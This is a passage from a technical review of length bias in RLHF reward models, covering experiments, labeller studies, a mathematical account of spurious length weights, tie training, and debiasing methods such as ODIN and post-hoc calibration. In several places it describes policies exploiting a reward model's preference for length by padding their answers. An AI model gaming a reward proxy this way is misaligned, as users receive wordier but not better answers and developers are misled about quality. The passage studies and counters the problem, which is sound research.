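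For the remaining method, the researchers trained a reward model once and recorded the difference between its scores for the two responses in each pair. They then dropped the pairs with large differences, in either direction, and trained a new reward model on the remaining pairs, about half of the original data. They hoped to remove easy examples that might be causing the reward model to rely on length.

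| Dataset | Training data | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Within-prompt correlation | Average length after PPO | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | no run | no run |
| WebGPT | Random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| WebGPT | Confident pairs dropped | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| Stack Exchange | Standard | 70.0% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
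| Stack Exchange | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack Exchange | Random pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| Stack Exchange | Confident pairs dropped | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
| RLCD | Standard | 80.0% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | Random pairing | 80.0% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| RLCD | Confident pairs dropped | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

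On WebGPT, balancing the training data removed the correlation with length but also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, which was so close to chance that the researchers did not train a policy against it. Some loss was unavoidable because longer responses are still preferred more often in the held-out data, and a reward model trained on balanced data cannot use that pattern. Even the standard reward model was less than six points more accurate than always picking the longer response, which would be right 55.7% of the time.

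Balancing the lengths of the training pairs reduced the correlation on RLCD only from 0.67 to 0.62. The preferred replies in RLCD came from a model that had not been told to be unhelpful, so they probably contain more suggestions and detail. If the reward model learned to give detailed replies higher scores, and the policy's longer responses contain more detail, scores would still rise with length after balancing.

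Random pairing was the only method that lowered the correlation between length and reward on every dataset without reducing accuracy, but its effects on the policy varied. On WebGPT, responses were 40% shorter than under standard PPO, with almost no loss in win rate. On RLCD, responses grew from 94 tokens to 112, even though the correlation had fallen from 0.67 to 0.43.

Dropping confident pairs had the opposite effect on WebGPT, where the correlation hardly changed but responses shrank from 230 tokens to 141. A reward model trained only on pairs with small gaps probably gives smaller score differences in general. At the same β, smaller differences change the policy less, even if they correlate with length just as strongly.

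The Stack Exchange run with balanced data is the strongest counterexample to the view that RLHF works only by adding length. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, 55 fewer than the supervised model's, and beat those of standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. The balanced reward model was eight points less accurate than the standard one, yet it trained a better policy. Using length to predict labels can raise a reward model's held-out accuracy, but a policy can exploit that reliance on length.

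Standard PPO's answers on Stack Exchange ran into the token limit, and several of those printed in the paper break off in the middle of a sentence or a piece of code. The judges may have preferred the shorter answers partly because they were complete, which would explain some of the 57%. The random-pairing run suggests that this was not the only reason. Its answers averaged 256 tokens, so they must have hit the limit about as often, and they still won 58% of comparisons with standard PPO.

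### Confident scores follow length

The failures of balancing raised the question of why a reward model would learn so much about length from labels that lean only slightly towards it. Singhal and colleagues looked for an answer in the course of training. They trained each reward model for five passes through the data, more than they used for their other experiments, and tracked every pair. After each pass, they computed

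confidence = score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response

The researchers discarded the first pass as noisy and averaged the values from the rest. A large positive average means the reward model scored the response labeled as better much higher than the other, and a large negative average means it scored that response much lower. An average near zero means it gave the two responses nearly the same score.

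Confidence stayed close to zero throughout for most pairs. The researchers grouped pairs by average confidence and measured how often the chosen response in each group was the longer one. The share rose steadily with confidence, from a minority of the pairs the reward model got confidently wrong to a majority of those it got confidently right. In both cases, the model had usually scored the longer response higher. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, which also had the smallest non-length gain.

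The confidently wrong cases matter most for the interpretation because they so consistently favour the longer response. A reward model that had learned to recognise quality would make some mistakes, but there is no obvious reason for them to follow length. Relying only on length would produce exactly this pattern, because the model would agree with the label whenever the longer response had won, disagree whenever it had lost, and score the two responses almost equally when their lengths were similar.

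The researchers inferred that reward models learn poorly from most of the data and depend on a small set of easy pairs in which length predicts the label. They found some support for this by removing parts of the RLCD data and retraining. The overall pattern was much the same without the middle of the confidence range, but confidence collapsed further towards zero without the easiest pairs.

A reward model can have low confidence without having failed, though. The gap between two scores is the log-odds that the higher-scored response is preferred, so if people split 60 to 40 on a pair, the correct gap is only 0.41. Even a perfect reward model should therefore produce gaps near zero for many pairs in a dataset with noisy labels. The training record shows that the most confident scores followed length, but it doesn't show that the remaining pairs contained better features to learn. The near-random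 accuracy of the balanced WebGPT model is consistent with there being few such features. Annotators' habits are one of several possible reasons the labels favor longer responses.

### The AI judges and the size of the models

AI judges produced all the win rates in the study, and the researchers warned that these judges may themselves favour length. Dubois and colleagues had found that their simulated annotators chose the longer output 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people. PPO's outputs were usually longer than the supervised model's and won between 58% and 63% of comparisons. A general tendency to pick the longer output would be enough to produce win rates of this size.

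Several results show that length alone did not determine the judges' choices. They narrowly preferred ordinary samples to the longest of eight on WebGPT, and they chose the 148-token answers over the 257-token ones on Stack Exchange. But they may still have favored length up to a point, or when it came with apparent detail. The study has no human judgements of the same outputs, which could have settled how much of the improvement was real. The bin analysis, the within-prompt correlations and the training record avoid this problem because they use the reward models' own scores.

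The experiments are also limited by model size, since a larger reward model might recognise good answers without relying on length. The researchers trained reward models with 13 billion parameters and found only slightly higher accuracy, which suggests that the data were the main constraint. They did not report whether the correlation with length changed. Even 13 billion parameters was small for the time, and the researchers acknowledged in the first version of the paper that companies with larger private datasets, such as Meta with Llama 2, might not have the same problem. The main experiments were also all limited to helpfulness and to responses of at most a few hundred tokens.

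These findings are about open reward models in 2023, and later models can behave quite differently. In tests on school mathematics problems, *One Bias After Another* found that an older reward model based on DeBERTa favoured correct answers more when they were wordier, while several newer models effectively penalised the added words.

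## Where the preference for length comes from

Singhal and colleagues traced the length bias of their reward models largely to the preference data, in which the longer response won more often than not. Annotators may prefer length itself, or longer responses may contain more of what they want. Developers can also introduce a correlation between length and the label when they assemble the pairs, even if no annotator cares about length. Most of the evidence since 2023 is correlational and fits more than one of these explanations, but a few experiments changed length, or a similar surface feature, without changing the content.

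### Human annotators

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) studied AI labellers, using as a human baseline HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers had judged in 2022. It plotted the workers' choices against the difference in length between the two responses and found that they tended to prefer the longer one. Anthropic had mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, so written instructions are unlikely to explain this preference.

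*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions per language on health, finance and local culture. Three workers used smartphones to judge each of 21,690 pairs of answers, and they could declare a tie. The researchers then computed how often the longer answer won at each difference in length.

People slightly preferred the longer answer, and more so as the gap in length grew. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and had a slightly weaker preference for length, choosing the longer answer about 60% of the time when the gap was 40 to 100 words. Beyond 100 words, the longer answer's advantage shrank. The researchers had capped answers at 300 words, and they suspect that very long ones contained gibberish, because many of the models wrote poorly in the languages tested.

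Both results are correlational. The pairs in PARIKSHA came from models of very different ability, and the analysis of length did not adjust for which model wrote each answer. If the better models also wrote more, longer answers would have won even among readers who didn't care about length. When the researchers reviewed individual cases by hand, they noticed that workers liked answers that explained things with examples, which also make answers longer.

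Annotators can rate length separately from quality. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected 40,476 human comparisons and includes the annotation guidelines. Annotators rate each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. On the verbosity scale, 1 means as concise as possible, and 5 means particularly long or wordy for what the prompt requested. A response can get a 5 for repetition or rich detail, and a concise answer can get a 1 even if it is wrong. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation is verbose.

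Verbosity should normally have no direct effect on which of two responses annotators choose, because irrelevant detail already lowers the coherence rating and missing information lowers the correctness rating. A developer with all these ratings could therefore check whether verbosity still predicts the choice when annotators rated both responses as equally correct and coherent.

Length can still influence the choice in two ways. The overall helpfulness rating, which carries the most weight, takes all the other ratings into account, including verbosity. Annotators may also choose by length when two responses tie on every criterion ranked above verbosity. The rule does not specify whether to favour the longer or the shorter one. If most annotators pick the longer response in such cases, a reward model learns little from these pairs except to prefer longer responses.

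### AI labellers

Developers have a strong financial reason to replace human annotators. Saito and colleagues estimated that one comparison cost about $0.05 with GPT-4 and $0.75 with a person. To test whether GPT-4 favoured longer answers, they had Vicuna-7B, a small open model, write 100 answers to each of three prompts: a travel blog post about Hawaii, an email to a professor and a blog post comparing smartphones. They chose creative tasks because answers to other kinds of prompt varied too little in length and GPT-4 was bad at judging them.

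GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to the same prompt twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers recorded a draw unless both verdicts agreed. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large enough. The strength of this preference varied across the three prompts, so no single correction for word count would have worked for all of them.

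Because a single model wrote all the answers, differences in ability between models cannot explain this result. Differences in content still can. As Saito and colleagues point out, Vicuna's longer answers may simply have been better. They therefore had GPT-4 judge pairs from HH-RLHF as well and compared its choices with those of Anthropic's workers. GPT-4 agreed with people far more often when people had chosen the longer response. The researchers turned this difference into a score:

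verbosity bias = P(AI disagrees | people chose the shorter) − P(AI disagrees | people chose the longer)

The score was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. This means GPT-4 disagreed with people 33 percentage points more often when they had preferred the shorter response.

However, a second human annotator would also score above zero, even with the same preference for length as the first. Suppose two people each choose the longer response 62% of the time and agree on 66% of pairs, as Dubois and colleagues reported for their human annotators. They disagree on the other 34%, and each person chooses the longer response in half of those. The second person therefore disagrees on 17/38, or 45%, of the pairs where the first chose the shorter response, and on 17/62, or 27%, of the pairs where the first chose the longer one. The second person's score is the difference, 0.17. GPT-4's score of 0.328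 is well above that, so GPT-4 probably did prefer longer responses more strongly than Anthropic's workers did, but by less than the score suggests.

Saito and colleagues also describe an earlier test, by Zheng and colleagues, that came closer to changing length alone. Zheng's team took answers consisting of lists, lengthened them by repeating items, and had AI judges compare them with the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded answers better more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time. On the score above, however, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are only 0.1 apart. Since GPT-4 rarely preferred answers with repeated items, its preference for longer responses in ordinary conversations must have had some other basis, such as added content or subtler padding.

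Preference datasets allow another comparison between people and GPT-4. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) computed the average length of preferred and rejected responses in several of these datasets.

| Dataset | Labeller | Preferred, words | Rejected, words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 192 | 160 | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
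| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | 13% |

The researchers concluded that GPT-4 typically prefers length and formatting more strongly than people do, but for length, one of its two datasets shows a stronger preference than the human dataset and the other shows a weaker one. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the response with the highest average won. The researchers suggest that this procedure reduced the influence of style. In AlpacaEval, every pair compares a model's answer with one by GPT-4, so the 36% partly reflects how long GPT-4's own answers are and how often they win.

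In PARIKSHA, people favoured longer responses more than GPT-4 did, which also counts against a general rule that AI labellers exaggerate the human preference for length. The size and even the direction of the difference between human and AI labellers seem to depend on the responses and the labelling instructions. All these figures are for GPT-4 and older models, which are several generations behind the best labellers available in 2026.

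### Information in longer responses

If longer responses usually contain more information, a preference for them may be partly justified. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate this part from the rest. They divide the quality of a response z to an instruction x, in the eyes of annotator e, into two components:

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

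D is desirability, the probability that the annotator accepts the response. It covers properties such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the response, which tends to grow with length. The researchers measured it as conditional entropy, which quantifies the information in the response that the instruction doesn't already determine.

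The researchers had GPT-4 answer the 805 instructions of the AlpacaEval benchmark under various added prompts, then judge each answer against its ordinary answer to the same instruction. An answer of equal quality should win 50% of the time. The first group of tests varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Biased, inconsistent, illogical and toxic answers all won far less than half of their comparisons, as did answers padded with broad, unrelated detail.

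In one condition in this group, the researchers pasted the ordinary answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without changing its information mass. The tripled answers won less than 50% of comparisons with the single copy, so GPT-4 did not reward length itself, at least when the added length was repetition.

For the second group, GPT-4 wrote concise or detailed answers with no instruction about desirability. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones in 66% of comparisons, while concise answers won only 16%. GPT-4 also wrote answers within fixed length ranges. The ordinary answers averaged 364 words, with an entropy of 0.569.

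| Permitted words | Average words | Entropy per answer | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Entropy rises with each row of the table, but the win rate falls in the last row. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, for example because very long answers become less consistent.

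Twenty-five researchers and professionals from the technology industry, working in groups of five, judged some of the same answers as GPT-4. They preferred the detailed answers to the ordinary ones 62% of the time and the concise answers to the ordinary ones 11% of the time. They chose concise answers even less often than GPT-4 did. Concise answers also leave things out, so this result doesn't show that people reward length itself.

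The same caution applies to the paper's test of ten reward models. All ten scored detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest, which Hu and colleagues present as length bias. But by their own account of quality, the detailed answers contained more information and should have scored higher. In the 14 preference datasets they examined, chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones, which is again a correlation.

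The decomposition assumes that desirability and information mass add together, but the tests show only that each matters, not how they combine. Another weakness is that entropy rises with new material whether or not it is useful. The WebGPT policy's padding about falling out of bed contained something new in nearly every sentence, so it probably raised the information mass. The copying test rules out a crude preference for more words, but a judge could pass it and still reward skilful padding, which is much harder to spot than three identical copies.

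One of the paper's examples shows that more information can also make an answer worse. A user asked only whether a tweet was offensive, which didn't require a long answer. Both answers were about the tweet, but GPT-4 chose the one with more than 500 words, while people chose the much shorter one.

Whether GPT-4 was biased here depends on the standard. Saito and colleagues use human choices, because an AI labeller's job is to stand in for people. By that standard, a labeller that shared people's weakness for padding would be unbiased. Hu and colleagues treat a preference for longer responses as legitimate to the extent that those responses are more informative. A third, stricter standard asks whether length itself causes the preference, but most of the figures for human and AI labellers cannot isolate a causal effect. The HelpSteer3 verbosity scale also accounts for how long an answer the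 question calls for, which neither study's definition includes.

### How the choice of pairs ties length to quality

Length can correlate with the label in a dataset even if every judgement is sound. Suppose a developer pairs answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one and always labels the strong model's answer as better. The strong model writes 250 tokens on average and the weak one 150, each with a standard deviation of 60. If the two lengths vary independently, the longer answer is labelled better in 88% of pairs. A reward model that only counted tokens would get those labels right, even though the developer meant to teach it quality.

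When preference data comes from a single pair of models, every habit that distinguishes one from the other, including length, predicts the label. RLCD, in which one model wrote both replies under different instructions, has the same structure. Drawing on many models, as NVIDIA did with 17 for HelpSteer3, weakens the link between length and the label because the better answer sometimes comes from a terser model.

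*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares direct preference optimisation (DPO) on response pairs from the same two models with DPO on judge-labelled pairs from a pool of models. The share of pairs on which the policy's implied reward favoured the chosen response differed by about 27% between the two settings. Training should have looked much the same if both settings taught only the intended preference, so the researchers infer that the two-model data exposed other systematic signals. Length is an obvious candidate, but the comparison does not show that it was one of them.

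A small imbalance in the training data can be enough to make a reward model prefer longer responses. Zhang and colleagues tested several reward models on pairs of responses that were identical except for one feature of style, with 200 pairs per feature. One of the models, FsfairX, was trained on a mixture of 700,000 preference pairs in which preferred responses averaged 167 words and rejected ones 140. The table compares FsfairX's preferences with how often each feature occurred in its training data.

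| Feature | In preferred responses | In rejected responses | Reward model favours version with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.4% | 1.7% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 15.0% | 10.8% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.6% | 5.2% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.4% | 15.9% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.0% |

For all six features, the reward model's preference was in the same direction as the difference in the data. That difference was less than one percentage point for every feature except lists, yet the model's preference was often strong. The comparison covers only one reward model, and some features, such as bold text and lists, occur together, so the effect measured for one may partly come from the other.

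Zhang and colleagues then removed every pair that contained bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored the list version higher in 51.0% of test pairs and the bold version higher in 57.5%. They then added a few pairs whose two responses differed only in the use of lists or bold text, and labelled the formatted response as better. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the figures rose to 77.5% for lists and 88.0% for bold text. For lists, adding pairs equal to just 0.14% of the data raised the figure to 71.5%.

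This experiment establishes cause and effect for formatting. So few pairs had such a large effect for two reasons. When two responses differ only in formatting, the reward model can fit the label only by learning about formatting, so the whole update affects that feature. The researchers had also deleted every other example of bold text and lists, so nothing in the data counteracted the added pairs. Length can't be removed from a dataset this way, because the responses in almost every pair differ in length, and in many pairs the shorter one wins. A length bias would therefore probably take more data to create.

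### From a correlation to a weight on length

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives mathematically when a model gives weight to a feature that should not matter. The paper analyses DPO, which for the simple model it uses amounts to logistic regression on differences between responses. Reward models learn the same way, so the argument also applies to a reward model that scores a response as w_c · content + w_ℓ · length.

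For each pair, take the chosen response's content minus the rejected one's, and do the same for length. Let m_c and m_ℓ be the averages of these differences over all pairs, A and B the averages of their squares, and C the average of their product. While the differences in score are small, the logistic function is close to a straight line, and training settles where

A · w_c + C · w_ℓ = 2m_c

C · w_c + B · w_ℓ = 2m_ℓ

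Solving for the weight on length gives

w_ℓ = 2(A · m_ℓ − C · m_c) / (AB − C²)

A reward model can come to give weight to length in two ways. The researchers call the first mean bias: chosen responses are longer on average, so m_ℓ is not zero, and training favours length from the first step. The second, correlation leakage, occurs when differences in length are correlated with differences in content. C is then not zero, and length receives weight even if chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average.

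In an invented example of how the two interact, A and B equal 1, C equals 0.5, and the average advantage in content is 0.3.

| Average advantage in length | Weight on content | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.40 |

In the middle row, chosen responses are longer, and length and content go together, but the two effects cancel and the weight on length is zero. This happens when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge by content alone, because the difference in content then fully accounts for the difference in length. Moya and colleagues prove only that the weight is "generically" nonzero, and this case is an important exception. The exception requires a reward model that can detect the content annotators respond to. If it can't, length serves as a substitute for the content it misses.

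In the first row, chosen responses are longer than their content explains. The data would look like this if annotators rewarded length, or if a developer paired responses from a strong, wordy model with responses from a weak, terse one. The equations don't show which cause is responsible.

In the last row, a developer has balanced the dataset so that chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average, and the weight on length becomes negative. The left-hand side of the second equation is the average product of the difference in score and the difference in length, and balancing forces this average to zero. Since better content still tends to come with more length, the reward model can bring the average to zero only by penalising length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their data, the within-prompt correlations were slightly negative on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, which fits this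 account. RLCD was the exception, perhaps because length and content went together more closely in the newly sampled responses than in the balanced pairs.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes the same limitation in a different method. The method adds pairs with tied content and labels them against the favoured style, weighted so that the average difference in style is exactly zero. This does not remove leakage.

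### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding pairs whose two responses are equally good but differ in the unwanted feature, and labeling each pair at random. For length, each of these ties would pair a long response with an equally good short one, and a coin toss would decide which counts as chosen, so neither length would have an advantage on average. Any weight on length then makes the reward model strongly favor the wrong response in about half of the ties, which raises the loss. Weight on content does not raise the loss on these pairs, because their content is equally good. Zhang's added pairs were similar ties, but they created a bias because their labels all favored the same kind of response.

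In the equations, ties increase B and only dilute m_c, m_ℓ, A and C. In the first row of the example, if ties make up a quarter of the data and their squared length differences are five times as large as those of ordinary pairs, the weight on length falls from 0.27 to 0.08 and the weight on content rises from 0.47 to 0.56.

More data of the ordinary kind would not have this effect, because it gives a more precise estimate of the same weights, including the unwanted weight on length. That weight does little harm while length and quality are related as they were in training, but it matters when the relation changes. In RLHF, the policy can cause this change by learning to add length without the content that used to come with it.

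The researchers used invented hotels to test tie training on a language model. Price, distance and rating determined which of two hotels was better. Building age, year of renovation, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees had no effect on quality but correlated with it in the training data. The table gives the share of test pairs on which the model chose the better hotel.

| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation suppressed | Correlation reversed |
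|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Ties removed most of the loss under reversal without hurting performance in the original setting. In a small neural network trained on artificial data, ties similarly raised accuracy under reversal from about 25% to about 70%. None of these experiments involved length, and the researchers call for tests on natural preference data.

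Ties are harder to construct for length than for lobby size. In the hotel data, the researchers could calculate which hotels were about equally good and pick the pairs that differed most in the irrelevant features. For length, a tie needs two responses that differ in length but are equally useful to the reader. As with the rewrites in Reber and colleagues' method, changing the length of a response tends to change its content too. The two responses don't have to be exactly equal in usefulness, but if the longer ones are usually a little better, random labels teach the reward model to undervalue whatever makes them better. Moya and colleagues leave open the problem of how to construct ties on a large scale. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) addresses a later step, choosing from an existing pool the ties that should most reduce reliance on the unwanted feature.

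Tie training also depends on someone judging that two responses are equally good. In the discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post that presents the work, a commenter accepts that the method can only reduce the weight on what looks good to a careless judge, and cannot take a model beyond what looks good to a careful one. If annotators mistake padding for substance even when they read closely, they will mark the padded response as better, and the pair will not enter the training data as a tie.

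## The first reward models built to ignore length, 2023 to 2024

When Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data by length, their reward models lost seven to nine points of accuracy. Between late 2023 and late 2024, other groups kept the data as it was and changed the reward model or its scores. Three of their methods target length directly. One trains a second model to absorb the effect of length, another splits the score into two parts, and the third subtracts the part of the finished score that length predicts.

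### A second model to absorb length

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Wei Shen and colleagues at Fudan University train two reward models at once on the same labelled pairs. The main expert is an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters. The bias-only expert has 560 million and should learn length and little else. The researchers combine them as a product of experts, a technique from 2002 that multiplies the outputs of several models:

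r̂(x, y) ∝ r_main(x, y) · r_bias(x, y)

Multiplying makes sense for positive numbers such as probabilities, while reward scores can be negative. If each output stands for a probability of winning, the product adds up the experts' log-odds. With d_main and d_bias for the leads that the two experts give the chosen response, the loss on a pair is then

−log σ(d_main + d_bias)

Each pair pushes d_main upwards with a strength of 1 − σ(d_main + d_bias). Suppose the main expert scores both responses equally, so d_main is 0, and the bias-only expert scores the longer response two points higher. The push is then 0.12 if the longer response was preferred and 0.88 if the shorter one was. Without the bias-only expert, it would be 0.50 in both cases. The main expert therefore learns mostly from pairs where length predicts the wrong response, and learning to reward length would do little to reduce its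 loss. After training, the researchers discard the bias-only expert and run PPO against the main one.

The formula doesn't determine which expert learns length, so the researchers rely on the tendency of small models with high learning rates to pick up simple patterns. They also add random noise to the bias-only expert's input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. The noise blurs what the tokens mean but doesn't change how many there are, so the expert can still detect length but has trouble judging content. Without noise, the small model could learn part of what makes an answer good. Training would then push the main expert less to learn it, and that knowledge would be lost when the researchers discard the small model.

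The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF and a second preference dataset, rm-static, starting from three supervised models. On HH-RLHF, the outputs of the model they call Alpaca averaged 513 before PPO, 689 after PPO with an ordinary reward model, and 586 after PPO with the main expert. These lengths are probably in characters, since the limit was 512 tokens. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method removed more than half the growth in length.

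Human annotators gave the new policy a win rate of 57% against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win, and GPT-4 gave it 60%. The figures against the supervised model were 54% and 56%. The higher win rates against ordinary PPO suggest that ordinary PPO had made the outputs slightly worse. The researchers acknowledge that the human evaluation used a limited number of samples.

Some length bias remained. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA.

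The two experts may also have separated length from content less cleanly than intended, because the bias-only expert probably learned something about content despite the noise. On held-out pairs, the BLOOMZ main expert was right 67.5% of the time and the bias-only expert 66.7%. When the researchers varied model size from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the bias-only expert's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 66.7%, closely tracking the main expert's. Counting tokens doesn't take billions of parameters, so an expert that learned only length should have had about the same accuracy at every size.

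Even so, the bias-only expert worked poorly as a training reward. A policy trained against it alone wrote outputs about as long as those from ordinary PPO. A separate reward model based on GPT-J, an older open language model, gave these outputs an average score of 0.148, compared with 0.191 for the supervised model, 0.221 for the corrected policy and 0.241 for ordinary PPO.

### Two scores from one network

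In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) separate length from quality within a single reward model. The model's last layer outputs two scores instead of one, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, both computed from the same internal features. They use only r_Q to train the policy.

The training loss has three parts. The ranking loss is the usual one, applied to the sum of the two scores:

−log σ([r_Q(x, y⁺) + r_L(x, y⁺)] − [r_Q(x, y⁻) + r_L(x, y⁻)])

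Together, the two scores must therefore still predict the label, including whatever length contributes to it. The length loss decides how they divide the work:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of responses. The first term penalises positive or negative correlation between the quality score and length, and the second rewards positive correlation between the length score and length. The sum reaches its minimum, −1, only when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it.

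The third part is |W_Q · W_L|, where W_Q and W_L are the weights that turn the shared features into the two scores. This term pushes the two sets of weights towards different directions in the feature space. A model could make both penalties small by setting W_Q to zero, so the researchers normalise the weights to prevent this. They compute the length loss separately for the chosen and rejected responses, then add all the terms with equal weight.

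They started from Vicuna-7B and trained the reward model on 22,065 human-labelled comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. In the test data, annotators preferred the longer response 66% of the time. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.422 for the ordinary reward model to 0.008, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

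Accuracy on two groups of test pairs gives a less tidy picture:

| Reward model | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the third loss | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

These figures imply that ODIN scored the longer response higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the annotators. It still favoured the longer response in a pair more often than the annotators did, even though its scores no longer correlated with length overall.

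The length loss probably explains the difference. Because it treats chosen and rejected responses separately, it mostly compares answers to different prompts. It therefore acts on the pooled correlation, which a reward model can lower without changing any predicted preference.

### The trade-off between quality and length

To compare policies, Chen and colleagues needed an evaluation that a wordy policy couldn't win by impressing the judge. They had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with Vicuna-7B's and computed

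win score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / n

They then plotted this score against average response length for many training runs. The upper edge of the points, the Pareto front, shows the best score any run reached at a given length. A better method should have a higher front.

Before testing ODIN, the researchers tried tuning PPO with an ordinary reward model. A stronger KL penalty limited the growth in length but also lowered the win score. Tighter limits on each policy update raised the front by about 2.5 points. Capping the reward helped at some thresholds, as did a fixed penalty per token, r(x, y) − α · length. But the settings interacted, and the researchers found no simple rule for choosing them.

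ODIN's front was higher than the ordinary reward model's at every average length from 210 tokens upwards, with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. (Vicuna's own answers averaged 220 tokens.) A front made from the best of many noisy runs tends to rise with the number of runs. This favoured the ordinary reward model, whose runs covered more settings and also included reward caps and length penalties. ODIN's advantage is therefore more convincing than one found by comparing two hand-picked policies.

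The researchers also had eight college students compare policies whose responses were roughly equal in length, at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens. The students preferred ODIN at each length, most clearly at the longest. One example shows what ODIN's policy left out. When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, it pointed out the mistake in 18 tokens. A policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty used 69 tokens, adding a reminder that this was basic mathematics and an offer of further help.

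### Subtracting the length curve from finished scores

Both methods require training a new reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing one, using only the scores and the lengths of the responses. They assume that each score is a sum,

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(length of y)

where r* is the score without bias and b is a bonus that depends on length alone. To estimate b from the scores, they make three further assumptions. The bonus changes slowly with length, and the data contain enough responses near every length. The third assumption, independence, is the important one. Whatever the lengths of two responses, the expected difference in r* between them is zero. If so, any average rise in score with length must come from b.

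The researchers estimate the bonus by locally weighted regression, which fits a separate straight line around each length:

1. For a given response, take the fraction f of all responses whose lengths are closest to its own.
2. Give each a weight of (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance in length from the given response and D is the largest distance in the group.
3. Fit a straight line to the weighted scores and read off its height at the given length.
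4. Repeat the fit a few times, with less weight on scores far from the line, so that outliers don't distort it.
5. Subtract the fitted height from the original score.

An invented example has five responses, with f set to 1 so that every fit uses all five. For the 300-character response, the neighbours 100 characters away get a weight of 0.67, and those 200 away get none. Because the neighbours are evenly spaced on either side, the line's height at that point is the weighted average, (0.67 × 2.0 + 1.8 + 0.67 × 2.6)/2.34, or 2.09. The table shows the results for all five responses after a single pass, without step 4.

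| Length in characters | Score | Fitted value | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.17 | −0.17 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 1.8 | 2.09 | −0.29 |
| 400 | 2.6 | 2.59 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 3.2 | 3.15 | 0.05 |

The longest response has the highest original score. After calibration, the 200-character response ranks first because its score is the furthest above what is usual for its length. The 500-character response scores almost exactly what is usual for its length.

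The method is cheap. Calibrating 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred responses were enough to produce a benefit.

### What calibration gained in 2024

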